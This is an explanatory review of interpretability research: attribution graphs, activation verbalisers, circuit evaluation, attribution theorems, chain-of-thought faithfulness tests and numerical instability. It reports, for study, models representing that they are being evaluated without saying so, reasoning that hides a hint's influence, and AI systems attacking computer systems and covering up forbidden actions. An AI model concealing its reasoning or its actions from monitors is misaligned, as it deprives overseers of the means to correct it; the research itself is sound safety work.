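In this formula, $W_{dec,s}$ is what the source adds to the residual stream, $J_{\ell\to t}$ describes how the frozen attention carries it to the target's layer and position, and $W_{enc,t}$ determines how strongly the target responds. For example, if a "Digital" feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.4 to a later feature, the edge between them is 1.2. The edges into a feature in the copy always add up to its whole input, so if the later feature's other incoming edges add up to −0.2, it receives 1.0 and becomes active when 1.0 is above its threshold.

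Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute value of each edge and scale the edges into every node so that they sum to 1. If $M$ is the resulting table of edges, the influence of one node on another along all possible paths is

$$B=M+M^2+M^3+\cdots=(I-M)^{-1}-I$$

where $M^2$ covers paths of two edges, $M^3$ paths of three, and so on. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, so a path with edges of 0.5 and 0.4 counts for 0.2. By default, the program keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output. This cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold, while reducing the behaviour explained by 20%. For another acronym, the default graph had 55 nodes, and a version with a less strict threshold had 236.

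People do the remaining simplification by hand. Three features were active on "Digital", each for the word in different contexts or capitalisations. Only the word's first letter matters here, so the researchers merged the features into one "supernode". The finished diagram has three main paths. Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promote features for saying that word's first letter in the right place, and these promote "say DAG". Other features detect that the text is partway through an acronym starting with N. "National" has almost no effect in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly influences where attention goes, which the graph doesn't show because the attention patterns are frozen.

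The findings so far describe the copy. To test whether they also hold for the original model, the researchers intervened in it, setting a supernode's features to the opposite of their usual activations. Suppressing the features for a word also suppressed the features for its first letter. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the "say DA_" features, as the graph predicts.

These tests are fairly coarse. The researchers changed several features at once, kept attention frozen during the test as well, and reported the range of layers in which the intervention had the largest effect on the output. A broader check of feature pairs found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence in the graph and the actual effect of removing the earlier feature. Another compared how the copy and the original react to the same disturbance. One layer later, their reactions had a cosine similarity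 of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, but the discrepancies compounded significantly over further layers, so short paths through a graph are more reliable than long ones.

### From Dallas to Austin, and where the traces stop

A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to Haiku. The model completes the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence or first worked out that the state is Texas. The graph contained both a shortcut from Dallas to Austin and a path through features for Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, because the researchers changed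 only the state and the answer changed to match.

Traces can also show that a model uses a different method than one would expect. Ameisen and colleagues found that Haiku adds 36 and 59 through parallel paths, rather than by carrying a one as people do. Some paths estimate the sum, while another computes the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they produce 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit but the wrong last digit. An engineer who saw only the 98 could not have told which path had failed.

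Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, their findings cover a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They published the successes, which prove that certain mechanisms exist but don't show how common they are.

Some of the failures have known causes. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't explain why the model attended to that word. In simpler models, the reason is that "Aunt" came before it. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter beside 1945 but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. In July 2025, Anthropic published a method that explains attention patterns through interactions between features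 and adds these explanations to the graphs.

Error nodes cause a different problem because they have no incoming edges, so a trace stops when it reaches one. The researchers gave Haiku a request for malicious software written in scrambled spelling and capitals, and Haiku refused. They could not trace where the refusal came from because almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node. The method is weakest on strange inputs like this one, where models are more likely to fail and an investigator may most need to trace the cause.

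The explanation can also lie in a feature that stayed inactive. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model made up a fact about somebody, a researcher has to find out why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but a graph normally shows only active features. Ameisen and colleagues found this mechanism by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin. Such comparisons work when the researcher already has an idea of which prompts to compare.

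The labels on the nodes are another source of error. Researchers name a feature after looking at the texts that activate it most, but features with similar texts can affect the output differently. In a test from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), researchers asked a model for the colour of grass. Two features active on the prompt seemed to mean "green", and that label accurately described when each was active. Suppressing the first did not change the answer, while suppressing the second changed it to "red". The first turned out to concern green as a numerical code on computers, and suppressing it changed the answer to a question about that code from green to blue.

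The cross-layer design makes traces shorter but risks hiding some of the model's computation. For an analogy about capital cities, paths averaged 2.3 steps with this design and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. In a similar prompt, the separate transcoders showed a chain of seven successive Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version merged into features at the first layer. Merging them saves the reader from interpreting the same thing seven times, but it also hides a loop in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other. If the original model has that loop too, the shorter trace is less faithful.

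### Putting activations into words

Other researchers translate activations directly, without building a graph. The oldest of these methods, the logit lens of 2020, treats an activation from a middle layer as if it came from the last one and converts it into a token. The newer Jacobian lens uses a table of slopes, averaged over many positions, to read out concepts at intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by sorting the activations into clusters, computing slopes for each, and giving little or no weight to clusters that produce poor readings. Their version more reliably picked out the intermediate concepts in a model's reasoning, which are concepts like "Texas" in a chain from Dallas to Austin.

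Single words can't express much, so several groups have trained language models to describe activations in sentences. Nobody has a large set of activations with correct descriptions, so *LatentQA* (Pan and colleagues, 2024) generates approximate labels, written as questions and answers about activations, and trains a decoder model on them. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) extends this to models that take an activation and any question about it. These oracles could recover secrets that developers had trained into a model, even though the secrets appeared nowhere in its conversations.

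*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that reading activations can beat reading the transcript only where the activations contain something that the input does not. An oracle that correctly reports the topic of a conversation does only what a person could do by reading the text. Recovering a hidden secret meets the stricter standard, so the test with secrets is more informative than a test of topic. However, the evaluators knew the answers and could ask a question to suit each task, whereas someone investigating an unexplained failure may not know what to ask.

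Natural language autoencoders describe an activation in text without needing a question about it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$, and the reconstructor receives only $z$ and produces an estimate $\hat h$ of the activation. Reinforcement learning then trains both to bring $\hat h$ closer to $h$. The idea is that if the reconstructor can recover the activation from the text, the text must contain much of the activation's information.

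The researchers used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model represented that it was being evaluated but did not write this. They had to confirm the findings with independent methods because training rewards accurate reconstruction, not true statements. For example, if the verbaliser writes "a letter from a Danish sailor" for every text about homesickness, the reconstructor can learn what the phrase stands for, and the score will be excellent even if no text mentions a sailor. In practice, the explanations do contain false claims about the input, and according to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), further training does not make these claims less frequent.

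A verbaliser is itself a large language model, so it is also opaque and can fill gaps with plausible guesses. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) reports that a single decoder, with a small adapter for each model, remains competitive with strong methods in which models explain themselves, although some earlier work cited in *Activation Oracles* found that a model is the best interpreter of its own activations. Sharing a decoder would let an auditor study many models with one tool, but any systematic mistake in the decoder would affect its explanations of all of them.

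A translation describes what an activation contains at one layer and one position, whereas an attribution graph is meant to show what produced the activation and what it led to. A verbaliser might output "Texas" for the Dallas prompt, but that would not show whether Texas influenced the answer. To find out, a researcher would still have to change the activation and see how the output responds.

### The change of priorities in December 2026

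Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand networks fully by splitting them into readable parts and describing how the parts interact. On 3 December 2026 it announced a different focus. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to reach, and that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Translating activations into text is proving more tractable, and tools that do this are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use.

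Partial traces are useful partly because the need for them is urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Investigators depend more on a model's activations when it writes down less. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic wants to establish what led to such incidents, and a partial trace this month would be more useful for that than a complete one in ten years.

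Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly and measuring the results. The change of course by two of the leading groups suggests that full explanations are not close, but it doesn't show that they are impossible. By contrast, Cammarata concludes from the recent work on single units that the outlook for understanding networks may be far better than the field had feared.

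Lindsey does not yet consider the new tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A monitor that translates activations can alert a person to something the model never wrote, but it can also miss a problem or describe one that isn't there.

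## How to tell whether a trace is true

Translations of activations, attribution graphs and written explanations can all be wrong, so a trace needs testing before anyone relies on it. Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace describes the computation that produced the output, whereas plausibility is how convincing people find the trace. For example, saying that Haiku adds 36 and 59 by carrying a one would be plausible and would correctly predict the answer 95, but it would be unfaithful because the model uses separate paths for the rough sum and the last digit.

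A trace can also be faithful without being complete. For example, a trace that describes only the last-digit path can be accurate about that path but doesn't explain where the 9 in 95 comes from. A faithful trace also isn't necessarily the only one, because a different trace may pass the same tests.

Barez and colleagues recommend scoring explanations separately for faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and usefulness to people. They observe that researchers often show that an explanation is easy to understand but pay less attention to whether it matches the model, which rewards persuasive explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *Evaluating Explanations* that some persuasive explanations correspond to nothing inside the model.

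### Switching parts off

A circuit is a part of a network's computation that researchers put forward as the mechanism behind one behaviour. The usual test is ablation, which means replacing some activations with a reference value and measuring how well the network still performs. If $M$ is the performance, then

$$\text{necessity}=1-\frac{M(\text{circuit ablated})}{M(\text{whole network})},\qquad \text{sufficiency}=\frac{M(\text{everything else ablated})}{M(\text{whole network})}$$

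An ideal circuit would score 1 on both and still be small. According to Barez and colleagues, real circuits rarely do this and typically explain 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour.

Both scores depend on the reference value. In the nine-parameter "exclusive or" network, setting $h_2$ to 0 gives the outputs 0, 1, 1 and 2. Three of the four are right, so the necessity of $h_2$ is 25%. Setting $h_2$ to 0.25, its average over the four inputs, gives −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. None of these is exactly right, so the necessity rises to 100%. Larger networks have the same problem. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Miller and colleagues (2024) in which common measures of a circuit's faithfulness changed with choices such as the reference value.

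### When several traces pass

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example small enough to count by hand. The network has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and six units. It outputs 1 when an odd number of the units are 1.

| Unit | Value |
|---|---|
| $v_1$ | the second input |
| $v_2$ and $v_3$ | the first input |
| $v_4$ and $v_5$ | 1 when exactly one input is 1 |
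| $v_6$ | always 0 |

Since $v_2$ cancels $v_3$ and $v_4$ cancels $v_5$, the output always equals the second input. Of the 64 subsets of the six units, 16 give the right output on every input when the other units are set to 0. Five of the 16 contain no smaller subset that works. One is $v_1$ alone, which copies the second input. The other four pair $v_2$ or $v_3$ with $v_4$ or $v_5$, and recover the second input by combining the first input with the "exclusive or" of the two inputs. Testing outputs can't distinguish these two algorithms.

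Requiring a circuit to be small doesn't establish that a trace is true either, and even "small" is hard to define. The subset of $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ looks minimal because removing any one unit stops it from working, but removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together leaves $v_1$, which works. In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván found a similar gap in the criteria of an influential circuit study. A circuit can count as faithful, complete and minimal under those criteria while containing a smaller circuit that also does.

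In 2025 Méloux and colleagues examined whether trained networks have this problem too. They trained small networks on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1, so that they could search every candidate explanation. In one strategy, they looked for a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpreted it. In the other, they started from an algorithm and looked for activations that carry it out, checking whether swapping activations between inputs changed the output as the algorithm predicts.

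Both strategies gave more than one answer. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also passed the swapping test perfectly, and a single algorithm could match different sets of activations equally well. The problem also arises outside exhaustive searches. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two published explanations of the same model, both apparently valid, whose mechanisms contradict each other.

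Méloux and colleagues discuss the possibility that having several explanations is harmless. Perhaps an explanation only has to predict what the model will do and help people change it, in which case several can be equally good. This is reasonable, but a circuit can reproduce the model's outputs without meeting that standard. In the six-unit network, flipping any one unit flips the output. Someone who believes that $v_1$ alone computes the output would expect flipping $v_2$ to change nothing. None of the five minimal circuits predicts the effect of every intervention, although all five reproduce the network's outputs perfectly.

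An engineer loses nothing by using the simpler of two explanations if both predict the same result for every intervention anyone might make. When their predictions differ for some intervention, the engineer can try it and see which is right. But a large network allows far more interventions than anyone can test, so two explanations may match on every test so far and still differ on a repair the engineer makes next year. People who want to understand how the model works, rather than control it, have a stronger reason to care which explanation is true, because two contradictory mechanisms can't both be the real one.

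### The cost of finding a circuit

Checking all 64 subsets of six units is easy, but a network with 1,000 units has about $10^{301}$ subsets, too many to check. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines whether a cleverer search could avoid most of this work. In one of the problems it studies, the search is given a multilayer perceptron, one input and a number $u$, and must find a circuit of at most $u$ units that gives the network's output on that input, or report that none exists.

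Many versions of the problem are NP-hard. If a method could solve every case of one of them in time that grows only as a power of the network's size, it would also give similarly fast methods for a large family of other problems that have none known. Most computer scientists expect that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it. Keeping the network shallow does not generally make the problem easier, and for many versions even approximating the answer is intractable in the worst case.

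Requiring the circuit to work on all inputs can make the problem even harder. A researcher can check a proposed circuit on one input by running it and the network once each, but checking it on every input requires ruling out every possible counterexample.

A less strictly minimal circuit takes little computation to find. Suppose a researcher removes units in a fixed order until none are left. The circuit works at the start and, if the behaviour needs at least one unit, fails at the end, so at some point removing a single unit breaks it. The researcher can find such a point by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 tests for a million units. Adolfi and colleagues call the circuit just before that removal quasi-minimal. It works and contains at least one unit it needs, but it may also contain any number of useless ones.

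The hardness results apply to methods that must succeed on every possible network, and training may produce networks that are easier than the worst ones. Other fields routinely solve hard problems. One step in a method by Hadad and colleagues is to find the smallest set that shares a member with every set on a list. This problem is NP-complete, but modern solvers often handle it quickly. Adolfi and colleagues answer that researchers know too little about which networks are easy to assume that theirs are, and they take the failures of existing search methods as evidence that the difficulty is real. Both points are fair. The theorems are a good reason not to expect a fast method that always finds the smallest circuit, but they don't show whether a particular circuit is wrong.

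### What input attribution can't establish

Input attribution can fail even when it takes little compute. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete, in a narrower sense than above, if the shares it gives to an input's features add up to the model's output minus its average output on some baseline inputs. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the share it would get if its function were the whole model. Two of the most popular methods, SHAP (based on Shapley values) and Integrated Gradients, have both properties.

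A model with a single feature is enough to show the problem. Suppose a lender scores applicants with one of these functions:

$$f(x)=x,\qquad g(x)=\begin{cases}3x & x\le \tfrac12\\[2pt] 2-x & x>\tfrac12\end{cases}$$

Both $f$ and $g$ give 0 at the baseline $x=0$ and 1 for an applicant with $x=1$. A complete method must therefore give the feature a share of 1 in both cases. But a slightly higher $x$ would raise the applicant's score under $f$ and lower it under $g$, so the applicant can't tell from the share whether raising or lowering $x$ would increase the score.

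The general theorem concerns a user who wants to know which of two behaviours a model has near a given input, such as rising or falling. Call the chance of correctly recognising one behaviour the specificity and the chance of correctly recognising the other the sensitivity, each measured on the model where the user does worst. For any complete and linear method,

$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1$$

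A coin flip gives 0.5 + 0.5, so the user has no guarantee of doing better than guessing. The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the input and that some baseline values lie outside that neighbourhood. It also requires the possible models to include ones that behave either way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this last condition. Linear models do not, and most attribution methods give the right answer for them.

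This is another worst-case result, but Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For the simple family $ax^n-x$ with a random $a$, a complete and linear method gets the direction wrong between 25% and 50% of the time under the conditions they set. In networks they trained on eight standard datasets, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at deciding whether to raise or lower a feature and at finding which features the model was sensitive to. Plain gradients could do better on simple tabular data, though not on images. The gradient is reliable when the change is small enough.

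People do draw such conclusions from attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' estimated survival. But in the "exclusive or" network with both inputs at 1, each input has a Shapley value of exactly 0, and switching either one off still changes the output. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest deciding on the question first and then running the model repeatedly with the feature changed, which is slower but answers the question directly.

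### Too coarse or too fine

Even a circuit that passes an ablation test may reveal little about the task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits for six tasks, including addition and school science questions, in five language models. They used two automatic methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which estimate from slopes the effect of patching each part. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they selected the top-scoring 10% of the parts. They defined the task's circuit as the parts selected for at least half of the examples.

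The parts were either large components (attention heads and whole MLP blocks) or individual MLP units. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for EAP-IG and the second is for RelP.

| | Components | Individual units |
|---|---|---|
| Number in a model | 234 to 1,188 | 229,376 to 350,208 |
| Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6%, 78.4% | 3.9%, 4.5% |
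| Extra accuracy lost when ablating the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7, 5.4 points | 29.4, 26.8 points |

The component circuits are consistent across examples but hardly specific to the task. For example, ablating the circuit for addition removes largely the same components as ablating the circuit for science questions. In one Llama model, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks. The unit circuits are specific to the task, but very few units recur from one example to the next. A small test with learned features instead of units gave a similar result, so using parts that are easier to interpret may not solve the problem.

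There were exceptions. The components that the addition circuit did not share with another task's circuit were specific to addition. Ablating them removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks. In a task about naming the right recipient in a sentence, ablating the unit circuit had no effect.

Low consistency undermines general claims about "the addition circuit" that are based on traces of single examples, but it doesn't prove that the individual traces are false. Haiku's trace for 36 + 59 includes features for a number ending in 6, and a faithful trace for 41 + 22 would have to include different ones.

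More worryingly, the two methods found largely different circuits for the same task. Their component circuits overlapped by only 23% on average, measured as the share of all components in either circuit that appeared in both. The EAP-IG circuits of two different tasks overlapped by 56%, so at the component level the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. Anani and colleagues report that EAP-IG circuits also changed markedly in another 2025 study by Méloux and colleagues when the researchers paraphrased the prompts that defined a behaviour.

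### What a certified circuit guarantees

Two methods published in 2026 replace some of this uncertainty with proofs. Anani and colleagues address the dependence on examples. To find an image network's circuit for "crocodile", they take a set of crocodile pictures, delete each one with 60% probability, and run an ordinary circuit-finding method on the rest. They repeat this 1,000 times. They certify that a unit is in the circuit if they can be confident that more than 95% of such runs would select it, and that it is out if they can be confident that more than 95% would reject it. They treat all other units as undecided and leave them out of the circuit.

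The guarantee follows from a short calculation. Suppose somebody replaces one picture. In 60% of runs that picture would have been deleted anyway, so the replacement can affect at most 40% of runs. A unit chosen in more than 95% of runs must still appear in more than 55%, which is a majority. In general, with a threshold $\tau$ and a deletion probability $p$, the result holds for up to

$$r=\left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

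added, removed or replaced examples. The default settings for images give $r=1$, and the method certifies each decision with 99.9% confidence. With larger sets of examples, the researchers reached 59 edits.

Stability is useful, but a method could pick the same wrong units every time. The accuracy figures can also mislead. On a set of especially difficult photographs, the whole network identified 7% correctly, while the certified circuits scored 94%. A faithful copy of the network should fail where the network fails. Each circuit was scored only on pictures of its own class, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to every picture would score 100% on crocodiles. The high scores are therefore better evidence that the circuits keep what favours their class than that they explain the network's decisions.

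Hadad and colleagues certify something closer to faithfulness. They join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. They then use a program that proves limits on a network's outputs to try to prove that the two outputs differ by no more than a chosen tolerance for every input in a region, such as all slight changes to a picture's pixels. A variant holds the picture fixed and lets the activations outside the circuit take any values that inputs in the region could produce. This avoids choosing between zero and the average as the reference value.

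The proofs found many failures that ordinary tests had missed. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, only 46.5% of circuits found by sampling agreed with the network throughout the region. On TaxiNet, a dataset used in verification research, 9.5% did. The certified circuits reached 100% on both datasets and were only slightly larger, but they took much longer to find, about 50 minutes for a CIFAR-10 circuit instead of a quarter of a second. So far the method works only on small image networks, because the proof programs can't handle anything close to a modern language model.

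The certificate covers agreement between outputs within the chosen region. It does not show that the names people give the units are correct, or rule out a different circuit that agrees just as well. All five minimal circuits in the six-unit example would pass a check that outputs agree on every input.

### Written reasoning and planted hints

Written reasoning is the easiest trace to obtain, and anyone can read it. To test it, researchers need to know something that influenced the answer, so they add a hint to a question and compare the model's answers with and without it. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) uses a hint in which the user proposes an answer but admits to being unsure. If the model switches to the proposed answer and its reasoning never mentions the hint, the reasoning has probably left out a cause of the answer.

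*CRoS* (2026) uses a careful version of the test. The researchers keep only questions that the model answered correctly without help, then add hints that point to wrong answers, so a switch to the hinted answer is hard to explain as a mistake the model was already making. The questions are open-ended, so the model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance. The score is the share of switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence. If 40 of 200 answers switch and 10 of those acknowledge the hint, the score is 25%. The other 160 don't count because the hint had no visible effect on them.

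*Two Regimes* does the reverse and keeps cases in which the model was wrong at first and right after a correct hint. Some of those answers may have improved only because the model sampled a better solution the second time, in which case a trace that doesn't mention the hint would still be true.

Studies also define acknowledgment differently, and they usually have another language model apply the definition. Suppose the reasoning rejects the user's suggestion of C and argues for A. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) counts this as acknowledgment because the text shows awareness of the hint. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) does not, because it requires the text to use the suggestion as a reason for its answer. The difference disappears if researchers count only answers that switched to the hint, as in *CRoS*. Otherwise, the same texts can get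 different scores, so percentages from different studies are not directly comparable.

Models trained to reason at length may produce more faithful traces. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which three such models were much more faithful than ordinary ones. That comparison used only one kind of hint (an opinion from the user) and one set of questions.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a text that omits the hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because a short text can't list everything that affected an answer. The researchers sampled many texts for each question and measured how the chance of finding a faithful one grew with the number of samples, $k$. With a hint attributed to a professor, this chance reached nearly 0.9 at $k=16$ for one small model, Gemma 3 4B, but stayed below 0.5 for two other models. For hints hidden in the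 question's formatting or metadata, more samples made little difference.

The contrast between kinds of hint is informative, but a figure of 0.9 is compatible with most texts omitting the hint. If every text had the same independent chance $q$ of mentioning it, the chance that at least one of 16 does so would be $1-(1-q)^{16}$, which equals 0.9 when $q$ is about 13%. Someone who reads a single text, as users and monitors usually do, would then miss the hint's influence about seven times in eight. "Incompleteness" may be a fairer description of the omission, but that reader would still not learn that the hint had influenced the answer.

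A hint can also affect the answer through the reasoning without being mentioned there. It might lead the model to write a step that it would otherwise have recognised as wrong, or push many sentences slightly in one direction. *Thought Branches* (2025) separates these possibilities by resampling the model from different points in the reasoning and measuring how sentences that the hint encouraged change the distribution of final answers. A reader who doesn't know about the hint could in principle catch a single bad step, but a slight bias spread over many sentences would be much harder to notice.

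*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) counts reasoning as faithful only if the text is enough to produce the answer, the answer depends on the text, and the text includes whatever in the prompt affected the answer. A text can meet any one of these conditions without meeting the others. For example, if a hint in the prompt changes the answer by causing one bad step in the reasoning, the answer depends on the text even though the text never mentions the hint.

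Each hint test also checks only for the influence that someone thought to plant. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* therefore also uses gradients to compare how strongly the answer depends on the prompt and on the reasoning. This method needs no hint, but a gradient measures only the effect of a very small change. Even if the answer depends strongly on the reasoning, the method does not show what shaped that reasoning.

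## How small disturbances grow or fade inside one network

A faithful trace shows which steps led to an output, but not how much the output would change if one of those steps were slightly off. Small errors are always present, because computers round nearly every number they calculate and a trained network only approximates the function its developers had in mind. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained a ten-unit ReLU network to square numbers between −1 and 4. Such a network can only approximate the curve with connected straight segments, so it was exactly right at a few isolated points and wrong by as much as 0.27 in between. Suppose it gave 4.27 as the square of 2, and a second, perfect stage squared the result again. The answer would be 18.2 instead of 16, so the error would have grown from 0.27 to 2.2.

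### The most a stage can stretch an error

The Lipschitz constant of a function $f$ is the smallest number $L$ for which

$$\|f(x)-f(x')\|\le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

for every pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$. The double bars stand for the length of a vector, so $L$ is the most by which $f$ can stretch the distance between two inputs. If $L$ is 3, an input error of 0.01 causes an output error of at most 0.03. Some functions have no such constant. Squaring has a constant of 10 for numbers between 0 and 5, but none for all numbers, because its slope keeps growing.

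The directional condition number is more specific, since it describes one input and one direction of change. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, define it as

$$\kappa(f,x,v)=\|J(x)\,v\|\approx\frac{\|f(x+\delta v)-f(x)\|}{\delta}$$

where $v$ is a direction of length 1, $\delta$ is a very small step, and the Jacobian $J(x)$ is the table of slopes of every output with respect to every input.

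When both inputs to the "exclusive or" network are 1, raising them by the same amount lowers the output by 1.41 times the distance moved. Raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves their sum and the output unchanged. The condition number is therefore 1.41 (the square root of 2) in the first direction and 0 in the second. No other input or direction gives a larger value, so 1.41 is also the network's Lipschitz constant.

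### Ten stages in a row

Suppose a computation has several stages, and stage $k$ should turn $x_{k-1}$ into $x_k=f_k(x_{k-1})$. In practice it receives a slightly wrong input $\hat x_{k-1}$ and adds a fresh error of its own, of size at most $\varepsilon_k$. The total error after the stage is $e_k=\|\hat x_k-x_k\|$. It can't be larger than the fresh error plus whatever the stage makes of the error it received:

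$$e_k\le\|\hat x_k-f_k(\hat x_{k-1})\|+\|f_k(\hat x_{k-1})-f_k(x_{k-1})\|\le\varepsilon_k+L_k\,e_{k-1}$$

If the first input is exact, the error after two stages is at most $\varepsilon_2+L_2\varepsilon_1$, and after three at most $\varepsilon_3+L_3\varepsilon_2+L_3L_2\varepsilon_1$. After $n$ stages,

$$e_n\le\sum_{k=1}^{n}\varepsilon_k\prod_{j=k+1}^{n}L_j$$

so the constants of all the later stages multiply each fresh error. When every stage has the same $\varepsilon$ and $L$, the sum is $\varepsilon(L^n-1)/(L-1)$, or simply $n\varepsilon$ if $L=1$. With a fresh error of 0.01 at each stage:

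| $L$ | Bound after 10 stages | Bound after 20 stages | First stage's share of the 10-stage bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.13 | 66.5 | 34% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 0.045 | 0.049 | 3% |

At $L=0.8$ the bound stays below 0.05 however many stages follow, because old errors fade as fast as new ones are added. At $L=1.5$ it grows without limit, and the earliest errors contribute the most to it. The recursion applies to any source of error, including the reconstruction errors in replacement models.

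These figures are worst cases because the bound assumes that every stage stretches the error as much as it can. Real errors are often much smaller. In the "exclusive or" network, the Lipschitz constants are 2 for the hidden layer and 2.24 for the output unit, which gives a bound of 4.47, but the true constant of the whole network is 1.41. The hidden layer stretches a disturbance most when both hidden units change together, and those changes partly cancel in the output, $h_1-2h_2$.

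The bound also assumes that all the fresh errors point in the same direction. If ten errors of 0.01 pointed in independent random directions and each stage passed them on at full size, they would typically add up to about 0.03 instead of 0.10. But errors with a common cause can line up, and then a total near 0.10 is realistic.

### Rounding errors in two language models

Many language models run in BF16, a 16-bit number format. Near 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart, and any value in between is rounded. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* that this rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Their example adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 1 to 0.0016 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives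 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same result.

A network computes many long sums, and the software that runs it chooses the order of addition partly by batch size, the number of requests it processes together, so the same request can produce slightly different numbers when a server is busier. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company quoted by Willison (2025), considers this the main reason that nearly all language-model services are nondeterministic, meaning that the same request can produce different text even if the program always picks the most likely token.

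Islam and colleagues measured what happens to disturbances of about this size in Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. They changed a prompt's input vectors by a tiny amount in a chosen direction. Then they divided the resulting change in the last layer's output vector by the size of the disturbance. This approximates the directional condition number, and it revealed three regimes:

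- **Constant.** Below a threshold that depends on the input, rounding removes the disturbance completely and the output is identical to the last bit. For one prompt in FP32, the threshold was around $10^{-10}$.
- **Chaotic.** Somewhat larger disturbances get through, but rounding errors dominate the response, which hardly depends on the direction of the disturbance.
- **Signal-dominated.** At a size of 0.1, the response follows the network's actual slopes, and some directions matter far more than others.

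More precise formats moved these thresholds to smaller disturbances but did not remove the regimes.

Islam and colleagues also moved the input in many tiny steps and divided each change in the output by the size of the step. The median ratio was exactly 0 for both models, while the means ranged from about 260,000 to 8.8 million. Most steps changed nothing, and a few made the output jump. The means are large mainly because the steps are so small. A jump of 0.0001 over a step of $10^{-10}$ gives a ratio of a million. The reported drift of the output vector never exceeded 0.015, and the leading token's average lead over the runner-up was at least 0.5 in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.

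Changes this small can affect the text only when two tokens are almost tied. To study that case, the researchers took the prompt "The capital of France is", where one token should be well ahead, and adjusted its input vectors until the top two scores were nearly equal. They then tested a fine grid of disturbances no larger than $10^{-8}$ in each of two directions. The grid broke into about 800 separate regions, and roughly 16% of neighbouring points had different winning tokens. A smooth boundary would have divided the grid into a few large regions, one for each winning token.

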